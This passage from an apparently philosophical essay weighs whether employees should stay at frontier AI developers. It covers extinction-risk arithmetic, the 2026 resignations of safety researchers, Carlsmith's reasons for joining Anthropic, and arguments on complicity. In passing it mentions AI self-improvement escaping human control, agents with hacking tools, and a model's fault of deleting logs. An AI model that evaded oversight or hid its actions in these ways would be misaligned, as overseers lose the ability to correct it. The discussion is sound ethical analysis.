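Häggström doesn't give a Faust parameter of his own, but he warns against applying one to each release separately. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. If each release independently carries a risk *p* of catastrophe, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent, that chance first falls below half after 35 releases, when it is 49.3 per cent.

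| Risk per release | Total risk after 10 releases | Total risk after 35 releases | Releases needed to pass even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 693 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 29.7% | 69 |
| 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 35 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 97.5% | 7 |

The releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the current way of building AI is deadly, in which case the first release will kill everyone. Surviving that release would show that later ones are safe, so the total risk would stay at 2 per cent however many followed. But later models will be more capable, so each may be more dangerous than the last. The figure of 35 is most useful as a warning to limit the total risk, not just the risk of each release. A society willing to accept a total risk of 2 per cent over 35 independent releases would have to limit each one to about a 1 in 1,700 chance of killing everyone.

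The same calculation applies to Ines. If she starts a training run every month for five years, and each run has a one in a thousand chance of damaging a hospital, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 6 per cent, even though the risk from a single run may sound tolerable.

### Doubts about the estimates

Informed people's estimates of the risk differ widely. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 per cent, and adds that nobody can test such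 predictions. That criticism is fair, because we have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and our survival so far is compatible with both figures.

The conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that the risk is small, the fact that many experts put it at 5 per cent or more suggests that they haven't. If their critics must show that it is large, figures that nobody can check are a poor reason to halt valuable work. Häggström gives a good reason for putting the burden on developers: they impose the risk. But someone who thinks the whole scenario is fantasy will see no more need for developers to disprove it than to disprove a far-fetched threat from a stranger who wants your wallet.

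In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, according to NDTV. He said this long before any model could break into a company's computers, so the comparison has little relevance now.

Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, but he rejects the orthogonality thesis in practice. He believes that education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their abilities, and he thinks the Allies won the Second World War partly because their better cause attracted better scientists. A machine that had mastered human moral philosophy might similarly come to question a foolish goal. This is some reason for hope, but most of the evidence concerns people, who start out with human sympathies, so it may not carry over to machines.

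He also replies to people who accept his 2 per cent that the chance of AI playing a central part in saving humanity is, he thinks, about as high, and perhaps higher. If so, building AI is more like driving an ambulance than a taxi, and the second step of the argument is weaker. Suppose that wars, pandemics and other dangers would have a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity this century without advanced AI, and that AI would cut this to 7 per cent while adding 2 per cent of its own. Building it would then lower the total risk slightly, from 10 per cent to about 9.

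But people who want to stop can compare building AI now with building it later. If a ten-year delay raised the risk from other dangers by one percentage point, but gave researchers time to cut AI's own risk from 2 per cent to half a per cent, the total risk would fall from 9 to 8.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would favour going ahead. But an AI system's power to save us is a reason to build it eventually, and only sometimes a reason to build it now.

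### From the company to its employees

The fourth step is about complicity. Even if Häggström is right about the companies, that alone doesn't show that everyone who works for them is doing wrong. An employee's share of the responsibility depends on what she knows, how directly her work leads to the wrong, and how much the wrong depends on her work.

Few people at a frontier developer can claim they weren't warned about the risks of AI, though they may sincerely disagree with their bosses about how serious those risks are. As Häggström points out, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a letter in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent.

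How directly they contribute varies much more. One mechanic might tune the taxi's engine so that it can make the jump, another might fit stronger seat belts, and a café might sell the driver his lunch. If the jump is wrong and all three know about it beforehand, the first mechanic is the most to blame. Pretraining staff are in her position. The danger Häggström describes comes from how capable the models are, and pretraining staff work to make them more capable, so they add to the danger even when everything goes to plan.

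Safety staff make a disaster less likely if their company would release its models anyway. But if the company would have held back without them, they have helped to cause the risk. Suppose a safety team halves the risk of each release, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the company would have released ten models without the team and releases fifteen with it, the total risk falls from 18 to 14 per cent. If the team's work makes executives confident enough to release thirty, the total risk rises to 26 per cent.

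Some people who condemn the companies make an exception for safety staff. In his March post, Aaronson described friends who asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence. When he asked whether they would rather he gave up his safety work there, they urged him to continue. Their position is consistent if they thought OpenAI would press ahead regardless. The exception is easier to justify for someone who looks for ways to make any company's models safer than for someone who writes the report that clears a model for release, because outsiders may trust that report more than it deserves.

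An employee may also think her own contribution is too small to matter. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa point out in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race between them remains irresponsible. The same is true of people within a company. A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone comes to 160 million expected deaths. If we divided those deaths among 1,000 people who contributed equally, each would answer for 160,000. A share of such a large wrong can be a serious wrong, though philosophers dispute whether blame divides in this way, and the figure doesn't measure how many lives one person would save by leaving.

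The argument supports a strong duty for pretraining staff to stop if its first two steps are sound. The conclusion that nobody should help is too broad for safety staff, because some of them may do more to prevent the wrong than to bring it about.

### The resignations of 2026

In 2026, at least six people publicly explained why they were leaving a frontier developer. Their reasons vary, and most differ from the argument above.

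Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes him as blaming a "whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI. He was proud of his work there but had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports his complaint that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to write and take a poetry degree.

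Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because it had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She pointed out that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She objected to how the company made money from its models, and her objection would apply even to a chatbot that could never threaten anyone's life.

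Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, announced in July that he was leaving over Google's deal with the Pentagon. According to NDTV, he thought the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had first gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that those commitments aren't binding.

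Coxon's reason is the closest to Häggström's. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his resignation post of 8 September, in which he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed at the company.

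Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but the blogger Zvi later noted in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he was right. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

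David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in October and blamed its culture. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that finding problems by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He considered staying to fight for this, but he and his colleagues were too busy with the next launch to change anything fundamental, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safeguards and can stop training or delay a release when it needs to.

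In December, Vie McCoy left a research job at OpenAI over a different fear, that people would survive and even prosper but permanently lose control of their future. *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines* (The Intellectualist, 2026) quotes McCoy's summary, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", a play on researchers' slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. According to Amar Ujala's Hindi report, *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, McCoy left because the work at OpenAI wasn't helping to prevent this outcome.

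Hitzig's stated objection would disappear if OpenAI dropped advertising, and binding limits on military use would have met Turner's. Robinson might have stayed if OpenAI had been slower and more careful. Only Coxon and McCoy objected mainly to where the race itself is heading, and even Coxon did not tell his former colleagues to quit, but urged them to "call for different conditions". The most sweeping doubt came from an Anthropic researcher who stayed. He told *The New Yorker* that he often wonders whether "maybe we should just stop," according to Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026).

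### The complaint that the warnings only spread fear

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days, and several journalists thought it did them little good. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that he offered no documents, named no project that a company should shut down and proposed no law. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear" and expected it to lead to terrible policy. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because he revealed nothing that the companies had kept secret. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argued that some of the most extreme views of the risk reached the public because fear attracts attention.

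Krietzberg is right that this was not whistleblowing in the usual sense, but someone who objects to building frontier AI at all may have no secret to reveal. The evidence for that objection is in what the companies openly say they are building and what their leaders say about the danger. Documents would help show that a company had broken its own rules, but Coxon didn't claim that.

Forlini's complaint that he gave people nothing to do is mostly fair, if a little overstated. He did mention agreements between American companies to slow down and a temporary ban on making models more capable, but he didn't explain how either would work, and his only direct appeal was to other researchers. A reader who worked in a shop or a school learned that she might be dead by 2030 but not what she could do about it. Still, Forlini doesn't think he did more harm than good. She credits him with giving up his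 shares and with making it easier for other researchers to speak, by setting a precedent for doing so without first assembling proof.

Ines could give the critics more of what they want, because she can name the run, the date and the hospital systems she is worried about, and can ask for something definite, such as a delay until someone has tested the isolation. If she accepted the argument for refusing altogether, her objection would be as general as Coxon's, and her company could not resolve it with a test finished by Monday.

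## The case for staying and reducing the risk

Someone can accept much of the argument for refusing and still take a job at a frontier developer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he eventually led research on how advanced AI might affect the world. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude.

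He thinks this technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it. He believes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. He agrees with Häggström about the danger and the benefits, but disagrees about what they imply for someone deciding where to work.

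### What a frontier developer can do

Outsiders usually can't study a company's newest model before it comes out, but the company's staff can. Carlsmith thinks this gives frontier developers unusual opportunities. They can study how to make the most capable models reliably act as people intend, which is called alignment research, and share the results. They can show governments and the public how a model misbehaves, adopt careful practices that rivals may copy, and support regulation that they would have to obey themselves. If Karim's team published its finding about deleted logs, for example, other companies could look for the same fault in their own models.

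Carlsmith is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly damage its business. Giving up a profitable model, for example, would cost the company far more than publishing a test result.

Carlsmith also describes a good objection to his own job. A document telling Claude how to behave could begin "seriously, do not take over the world", but the hard part would be building an AI that obeys, and drafting the document doesn't solve that problem. He gives the objection some weight but thought the work worth trying, partly because he would learn firsthand about decisions he had only written about.

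### Whether Anthropic does more good than harm

Carlsmith weighs these opportunities against the harm Anthropic adds by intensifying the race, speeding up progress and perhaps releasing something dangerous. He thinks the good outweighs the harm on average across possible outcomes, but he is less sure of this than he would like.

It is hard to be sure whether Anthropic reduces the risk of catastrophe overall. To use invented figures, suppose the risk would be 20 per cent if Anthropic didn't exist, and that its research and influence cut this by 3 percentage points. The total would fall to 19 per cent if the extra competition added 2 points, but rise to 21 per cent if it added 4. Nobody can measure either effect to within a few points.

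Carlsmith also tried imagining the industry without Anthropic, and felt worse about that world. But he warns that anyone who tries this has to imagine what the company's staff would be doing instead. Many of them might be working on safety for a university, a government or a competitor, so some of the good Anthropic does would happen anyway.

Evidence from the year after he joined supports both sides. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from October 2026, reviews a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its head. Amodei's examples of responsible conduct included delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, and Zvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot. Calvin's counterexamples included $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also pointed out that Anthropic had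 dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk.

The dropped commitment matters most for Carlsmith's case. He had written that Anthropic might one day have to leave the AI race unilaterally, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Anthropic could still leave, but its employees now have less reason to expect it to.

### Working for a harmful employer

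Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, Carlsmith doesn't think that settles whether he should work there. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing. Somebody who joins a harmful organisation should therefore expect to do harm, though her own work may have the opposite effect.

A nurse in a prison that holds people for their political opinions treats prisoners who would otherwise go without care. She also makes the prison a little easier to run, and the governor may show her clinic to visiting inspectors. If the prisoners gain more from her work than the governor does, it reduces harm, even though the prison should not exist. A guard would find it much harder to claim that his work reduces harm.

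It can be wrong to take part in something even when taking part helps. Carlsmith raises this problem but doesn't try to resolve it in detail. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that certain people he knows are right to do safety work at AI companies, including companies he thinks are worse than Anthropic. This is the weakest step in his case, because a reader who thinks such work is wrong won't share the intuition.

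His examples are people who work on safety, so they support Karim's case more than Ines's. She trains the models and makes them more capable. To defend her job, she would probably have to make the larger claim that her employer, whether Anthropic or another company, does more good than harm.

### Why one company might not stop alone

Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He does not think it follows that Anthropic should stop at once. Similarly, a fisherman can support a ban on cod fishing because the stock is collapsing, and still doubt that he should sell his boat while every other boat goes out. A ban would save the cod, but if he quit alone, the others might just catch the fish he left.

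Some people compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On some theories of rational choice, a participant should act as she would want everyone who reasons like her to act, which might mean stopping. Carlsmith replies that some companies apparently intend to go ahead regardless. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so a decision by Anthropic to stop would be no evidence about what they will do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, similarly told the interviewer Wiblin that not everyone in the race secretly wants to slow down, since some don't believe in the risks at all.

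This reasoning is convenient for any company that wants to continue, and each company can use it by pointing to the others. Coxon, who had worked at two of these companies, complained of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. A company that relies on the argument should therefore be able to say which rival would carry on, how far behind that rival is and why that rival's model would be more dangerous.

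Stopping alone might also influence governments and other developers, besides removing one competitor. Karnofsky thought that if an AI's danger was uncertain, the decision to pause would depend on how the world would react. Governments might take the warning seriously and pass strict laws, or people might laugh at it and continue the race. He admitted that this was a difficult political judgment. Whether Anthropic would be right to stop could therefore change from one year to the next.

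### Hubinger's reply to Coxon

Carlsmith named Evan Hubinger as one of the people whose work at Anthropic seemed right to him. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Hubinger publicly agreed with him within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes his estimate that there is a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence, and he saw no clear sign that one was on the way.

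Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he qualified this view, saying he thinks the risk from present models is low. He fears a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than the company had expected.

The qualification gives a safety researcher a reason to stay, at least for now. If today's models are fairly safe to study, he can learn from them before anyone builds dangerous ones. The qualification is less reassuring for Ines, because training runs like hers are steps towards the systems that Hubinger fears.

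Anthropic's best efforts are, by themselves, a poor reason to stay. A surgeon who has no plan for an operation shouldn't begin just because she will try hard. But she might have to operate if the patient would otherwise go to a more careless surgeon. Hubinger's position therefore depends, like Carlsmith's, on what Anthropic's rivals would do.

Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that many AI researchers hold this belief and that people have been writing about it since the mid-2000s, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that such statements are sincere and not, as some readers thought, publicity, though a sincere estimate can still be far too high or too low.

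### Conditions for staying

Staying is right only on certain terms, if at all. Carlsmith negotiated some of his before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he may write freely about other matters, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He plans to manage his finances so that he can leave comfortably. If he can't write as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave, and if he decides joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and go.

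These are better terms than most employees have. Carlsmith could insist on them because he was already a well-known writer on AI risk, whereas Ines already has a contract and a manager who wants an answer by Monday. But even his terms restrict him on the subject on which he has the most inside knowledge. In a lecture at Yale on how to write a constitution like Claude's, he told the audience that he was speaking only for himself (Carlsmith 2026, *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

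*Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024) proposes eight rules for anyone building AI that can do most of what humans can. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, wrote them mainly for companies and governments, but an employee can use them to judge her employer.

| Saunders's principle | What Ines could ask |
|---|---|
| Seek as broad and legitimate authority for decisions as possible | Who outside the company has agreed to this risk? |
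| Impose significant risks only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit | Would experts who own no shares accept the evidence? |
| Have an exit strategy when racing | What would make us stop? |
| Keep accurate information about the race | How far behind are our rivals, and how do we know? |
| Weigh a rival's victory against the risks of racing | Would their model really be more dangerous than ours? |
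| Seriously attempt alternatives to racing | Have we offered our rivals an agreement? |
| Give no power to people or bodies that nobody can hold accountable | Who can overrule the chief executive? |
| Notice when you can't uphold your own principles | Which of these questions have I stopped asking? |

Saunders imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and hoped he would have resigned, as Rotblat did, when it became clear that Hitler wouldn't get the bomb. Rotblat's decision depended on knowing how close Germany was to a bomb. Researchers who never ask how close their competitors are could keep racing after they no longer have a reason to.

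The second principle is the hardest to apply. Saunders first suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. After a reader objected that this would severely hamper even honest and careful developers, he preferred to require something like a 95 per cent chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for bias. If Carlsmith is right about the danger, Ines's manager could meet that standard for a frontier model only by counting the harm that rivals would otherwise do.

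Saunders's time at OpenAI shows that insiders can improve a company's safety policy, but that the gains may not last. When the company drafted a safety framework, he and several colleagues argued that it should promise not to release systems in its two highest risk categories unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. But the chief executive kept the main say over whether a system was safe enough, and many or all of those who had spoken up later left. Saunders had planned to leave quietly until he learned that OpenAI expected departing staff to sign an agreement under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo these agreements, after pressure from inside and outside.

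He doesn't condemn everyone who stays. He later said that an employee might decide in advance how likely a campaign for a pause must be to succeed before she would quit to support it. Karim could write down that he will leave if the company releases a model over his team's written objection, or forbids him to describe a danger to a regulator. He should show these conditions to someone outside the company, because otherwise he may find a reason to revise them whenever one is met.

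### Owning shares in the company

Readers of Carlsmith's post pressed him hardest about money. One asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. The reader thought that someone who judges a model's safety shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum by finding it unsafe.

The sums have grown since then. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. At that price, an employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of the company would have shares worth $20 million, and she would lose $2 million if a delay for safety cut the company's value by a tenth.

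Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. But he cared about what he could do with the money, including giving it away, helping his family and paying for his own future projects. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. He also noted that a salary can bias employees, who may keep quiet to protect it.

Another Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his shares influencing him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He thought his friends, his secure and prestigious job and his fear of hurting people's feelings biased him far more. A reader answered that people often don't know what influences their decisions, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence that it isn't there. The employee granted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

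The reader was right about the evidence. The employee may also have been right that his friends were a source of bias, but that is no reason to keep the bias that comes from owning shares, especially when the company could remove it by paying safety staff in cash. Their cash pay would have to match what other staff get in cash and shares. Otherwise, as Carlsmith pointed out, some researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on making models more capable instead.

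Some employees promise their shares to charity. The employee who defended keeping his shares had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of them. This shows that he wasn't simply trying to get rich, but much of the conflict of interest remains, because someone who wants to fund good causes also hopes the shares will rise. One reader suggested that owning shares can help a researcher who urges colleagues to accept a costly delay, because she can say that she will lose money too. That may persuade her colleagues, but the public can't easily tell which decisions cost the company money.

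### Judgment and reputation

Someone who spends every day with colleagues who think the work is justified may come to agree for no good reason. Carlsmith had published his main views before joining, so others can see whether they change, and he means to stay in touch with people who disagree. But he wouldn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, since he might learn something that ought to change his mind. He could partly distinguish learning from conformity by asking whether he could show an outsider the evidence that persuaded him, though that test fails when the evidence is confidential.

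Carlsmith's presence may also make Anthropic look safer than it is. Parnas made a similar charge against experts who stayed on the missile-defence programme despite doubting it would work. Carlsmith can answer this charge better than they could, because he stated his doubts in public. He endorses Anthropic to some extent, since he would feel less comfortable at some of its competitors, but he won't defend everything it does. But far more people will hear that a philosopher worried about extinction has joined the company than will read his reservations.

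One reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Several employees of frontier developers had signed. Carlsmith said that he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think more about the condition of public support, and might still sign. His reply is reasonable, but employees have to use their freedom to speak if it is to protect the public.

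He also worries that too many safety researchers are gathering at one company, where they may start to think alike and grow reluctant to criticise it. He accepts that he makes this problem worse. Saunders adds that if all the talented people work for AI companies, governments and independent groups will have no one able to check what the companies claim.

### The charge of inconsistency

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks Hubinger's frankness makes matters worse. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accuses Anthropic's staff of admitting that they are building something like a weapon of mass destruction that they will probably set off by accident, then declaring that they have no interest in stopping.

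Hubinger didn't declare that, and a person can fear a technology and work on it without contradiction. Firefighters sometimes start a fire to burn away the fuel in front of a larger one, knowing that theirs could get out of control. They are being consistent, but that doesn't give them permission to burn down a stranger's house. Newport's complaint is much stronger if it is about who gave Anthropic the right to take the risk, and on that point Carlsmith agrees with him that no private company should have that right.

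Newport proposes that companies stop increasing the power of AI agents that have hacking tools, run for days without supervision, and have few limits on what they may do. He thinks this would cost almost no revenue, though he gives no figures. It might well prevent more break-ins. But Hubinger said he was worried about AI that improves itself, and an agent could help design its successor without any hacking tools. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, so his proposal addresses the danger he believes in better than the one Hubinger described.

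Olson asks why superintelligence would make everyone safer if Anthropic built it first. Anthropic wrote in June that slowing down would be good, but that letting "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. This explains why a careful company might want a lead, but a lead is valuable only if the company uses it. If Anthropic built superintelligence six months before its rivals and still had no way to control it, the disaster would just happen six months sooner. Its staff would need to believe that it would spend those months solving the problem or persuading others to stop.

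### Safety work that might raise the eventual harm

Carlsmith's case assumes that safety work makes people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give an argument that it may do the reverse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so it would be wrong to give it to her. She should fall now, while she would only break a few bones. Their argument about AI has the same form:

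1. AI will certainly fail badly at some point, for example by killing at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. If we do safety work, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't do safety work of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues offer this partly as a puzzle, since plausible premises lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone believes, but the argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose that without safety work an early failure would kill 10,000 people and frighten everyone into stopping, while with safety work a later failure would kill a million. Safety work would then reduce expected deaths only if it had a better than 99 per cent chance of preventing failure altogether.

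An optimist would deny that failure is certain, and Carlsmith's estimate implies that it is not. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will. First, every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Second, control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage requires no precision. Third, if developers used AI for protection, its power to protect might roughly match its power to harm, but a single period in which protection fell behind could still cause a disaster.

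These reasons for pessimism don't make failure certain, and they don't apply to every kind of safety work. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. A system that limits what an AI can reach after it goes wrong is more like a handle than like chalk.

They also discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. So the aim can't always be to keep the first disaster small. They reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that an early one may lead people to prevent them. Coxon's view offers a little evidence for this, since he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made American companies more likely to agree with each other to slow down.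 But if developers respond to a small disaster by fixing one fault and carrying on, it will have killed people without preventing the larger one.

The argument is therefore most worrying for safety staff whose work makes a company confident enough to release many more models. Karim's evaluations have that effect if his company uses them only to approve releases. If a bad result can stop a release, or gives a government grounds to halt the work, his role is closer to persuading the company to stop.

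## Whether one person's refusal changes anything

If Ines refuses to start the run on Monday, a colleague may start it the same day. The philosopher Bernard Williams told the best-known story about this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and the strain of living on his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says that the work will continue whatever George decides, and that if he declines, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster. The older chemist wants George to take the post partly because he is alarmed by the other man's zeal.

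If only the results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed later. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge an act by how much happiness it produces, would find this answer obvious, but he thought it was wrong.

### What Williams concluded about integrity

Utilitarianism is one form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Williams argued that consequentialists must hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea he called negative responsibility. On that view, if George declined, he would be as responsible for the keener man's extra weapons research as if he had done it himself.

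Williams replied that George's opposition to these weapons is more than a taste he can give up for a salary, and may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Under the calculation, he must set it aside because a stranger is eager to do the work, so other people's bad plans determine what he does. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity."

A utilitarian might try to reach the same verdict by counting how miserable George would be in the laboratory. Williams rejected this argument because, if taking the job really is best, George's guilt about it is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and one man's mistaken feelings can't count for much. Williams's point was that George would be acting against his convictions, which is different from being unhappy.

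Williams did not think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his other story, a captain in a South American town is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one himself. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it, though he thought utilitarians were too quick to find the answer obvious.

People who stay at frontier developers to reduce the risk often see themselves as closer to Jim than to George. If Carlsmith's work cut the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 people on average, and his discomfort at working for such a company would look small by comparison. But Jim can see the captives, and we are meant to assume that the captain will keep his word, whereas Carlsmith has to guess whether his work lowers or raises the risk, and by how much.

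### Glover on "someone else will"

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover noticed that hired killers and police torturers could use the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs. Few of us would accept it from a torturer, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if only results matter.

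Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. The bandits feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concluded that when a harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it.

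That doesn't answer someone who says that a replacement would contribute the same share. Glover thought it didn't help to ask, as people often do, what would happen if everybody did the same. Once we describe the scientist's situation fully, the question becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist took weapons work whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and again nothing would change. Leaving out those details can lead to dangerous advice. For example, a country that disarms alone because universal disarmament would be good may be destroyed.

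He thought the side effects were more likely to provide an answer. The scientist who declines can look for useful research to do instead, whereas the man who would replace him probably wasn't choosing his work for its usefulness. Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research if he joins it. If he turns the job down on principle, he makes the field slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job, the applicant who loses out will complain about the job market and do neither. Taking the job with a secret plan to work slowly is also dangerous, because a person who deceives his employer every day for years may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

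Some side effects are self-reinforcing. Glover called these spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells makes the next more likely to sell. A refusal might start a spiral among researchers, but nobody can tell beforehand how many refusals that would take.

Glover admitted that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist much like George, with a large family and no other prospects, might be right to take the job if nobody would notice a refusal.

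He also argued, in direct reply to Williams, that someone can decide a moral feeling is exaggerated without losing his integrity, as when a person who recoils from animal experiments comes to accept some for the sake of medicine. He thought people confuse admiring someone's character with approving of his act. If Jim said he simply couldn't pull the trigger, we might see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he said he had read Williams and was letting nineteen people die to preserve his integrity, we would think he cared absurdly much about his own virtue.

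Glover's reply is strong against a refusal that leads to nineteen more deaths, but Williams had largely conceded that such a refusal would be wrong. The reply is much weaker against George's refusal, which at most makes the work in one laboratory somewhat faster.

### An illustration with numbers

The size of the disagreement depends on four quantities and a probability. Suppose a researcher who takes a post adds *a* points of risk by making models more capable and removes *m* points through her care. Her replacement would add *a′* and remove *m′*, and there is a probability *r* that the company fills the post if she declines. Taking the post instead of declining then changes the total risk by

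(*a* − *m*) − *r*(*a′* − *m′*).

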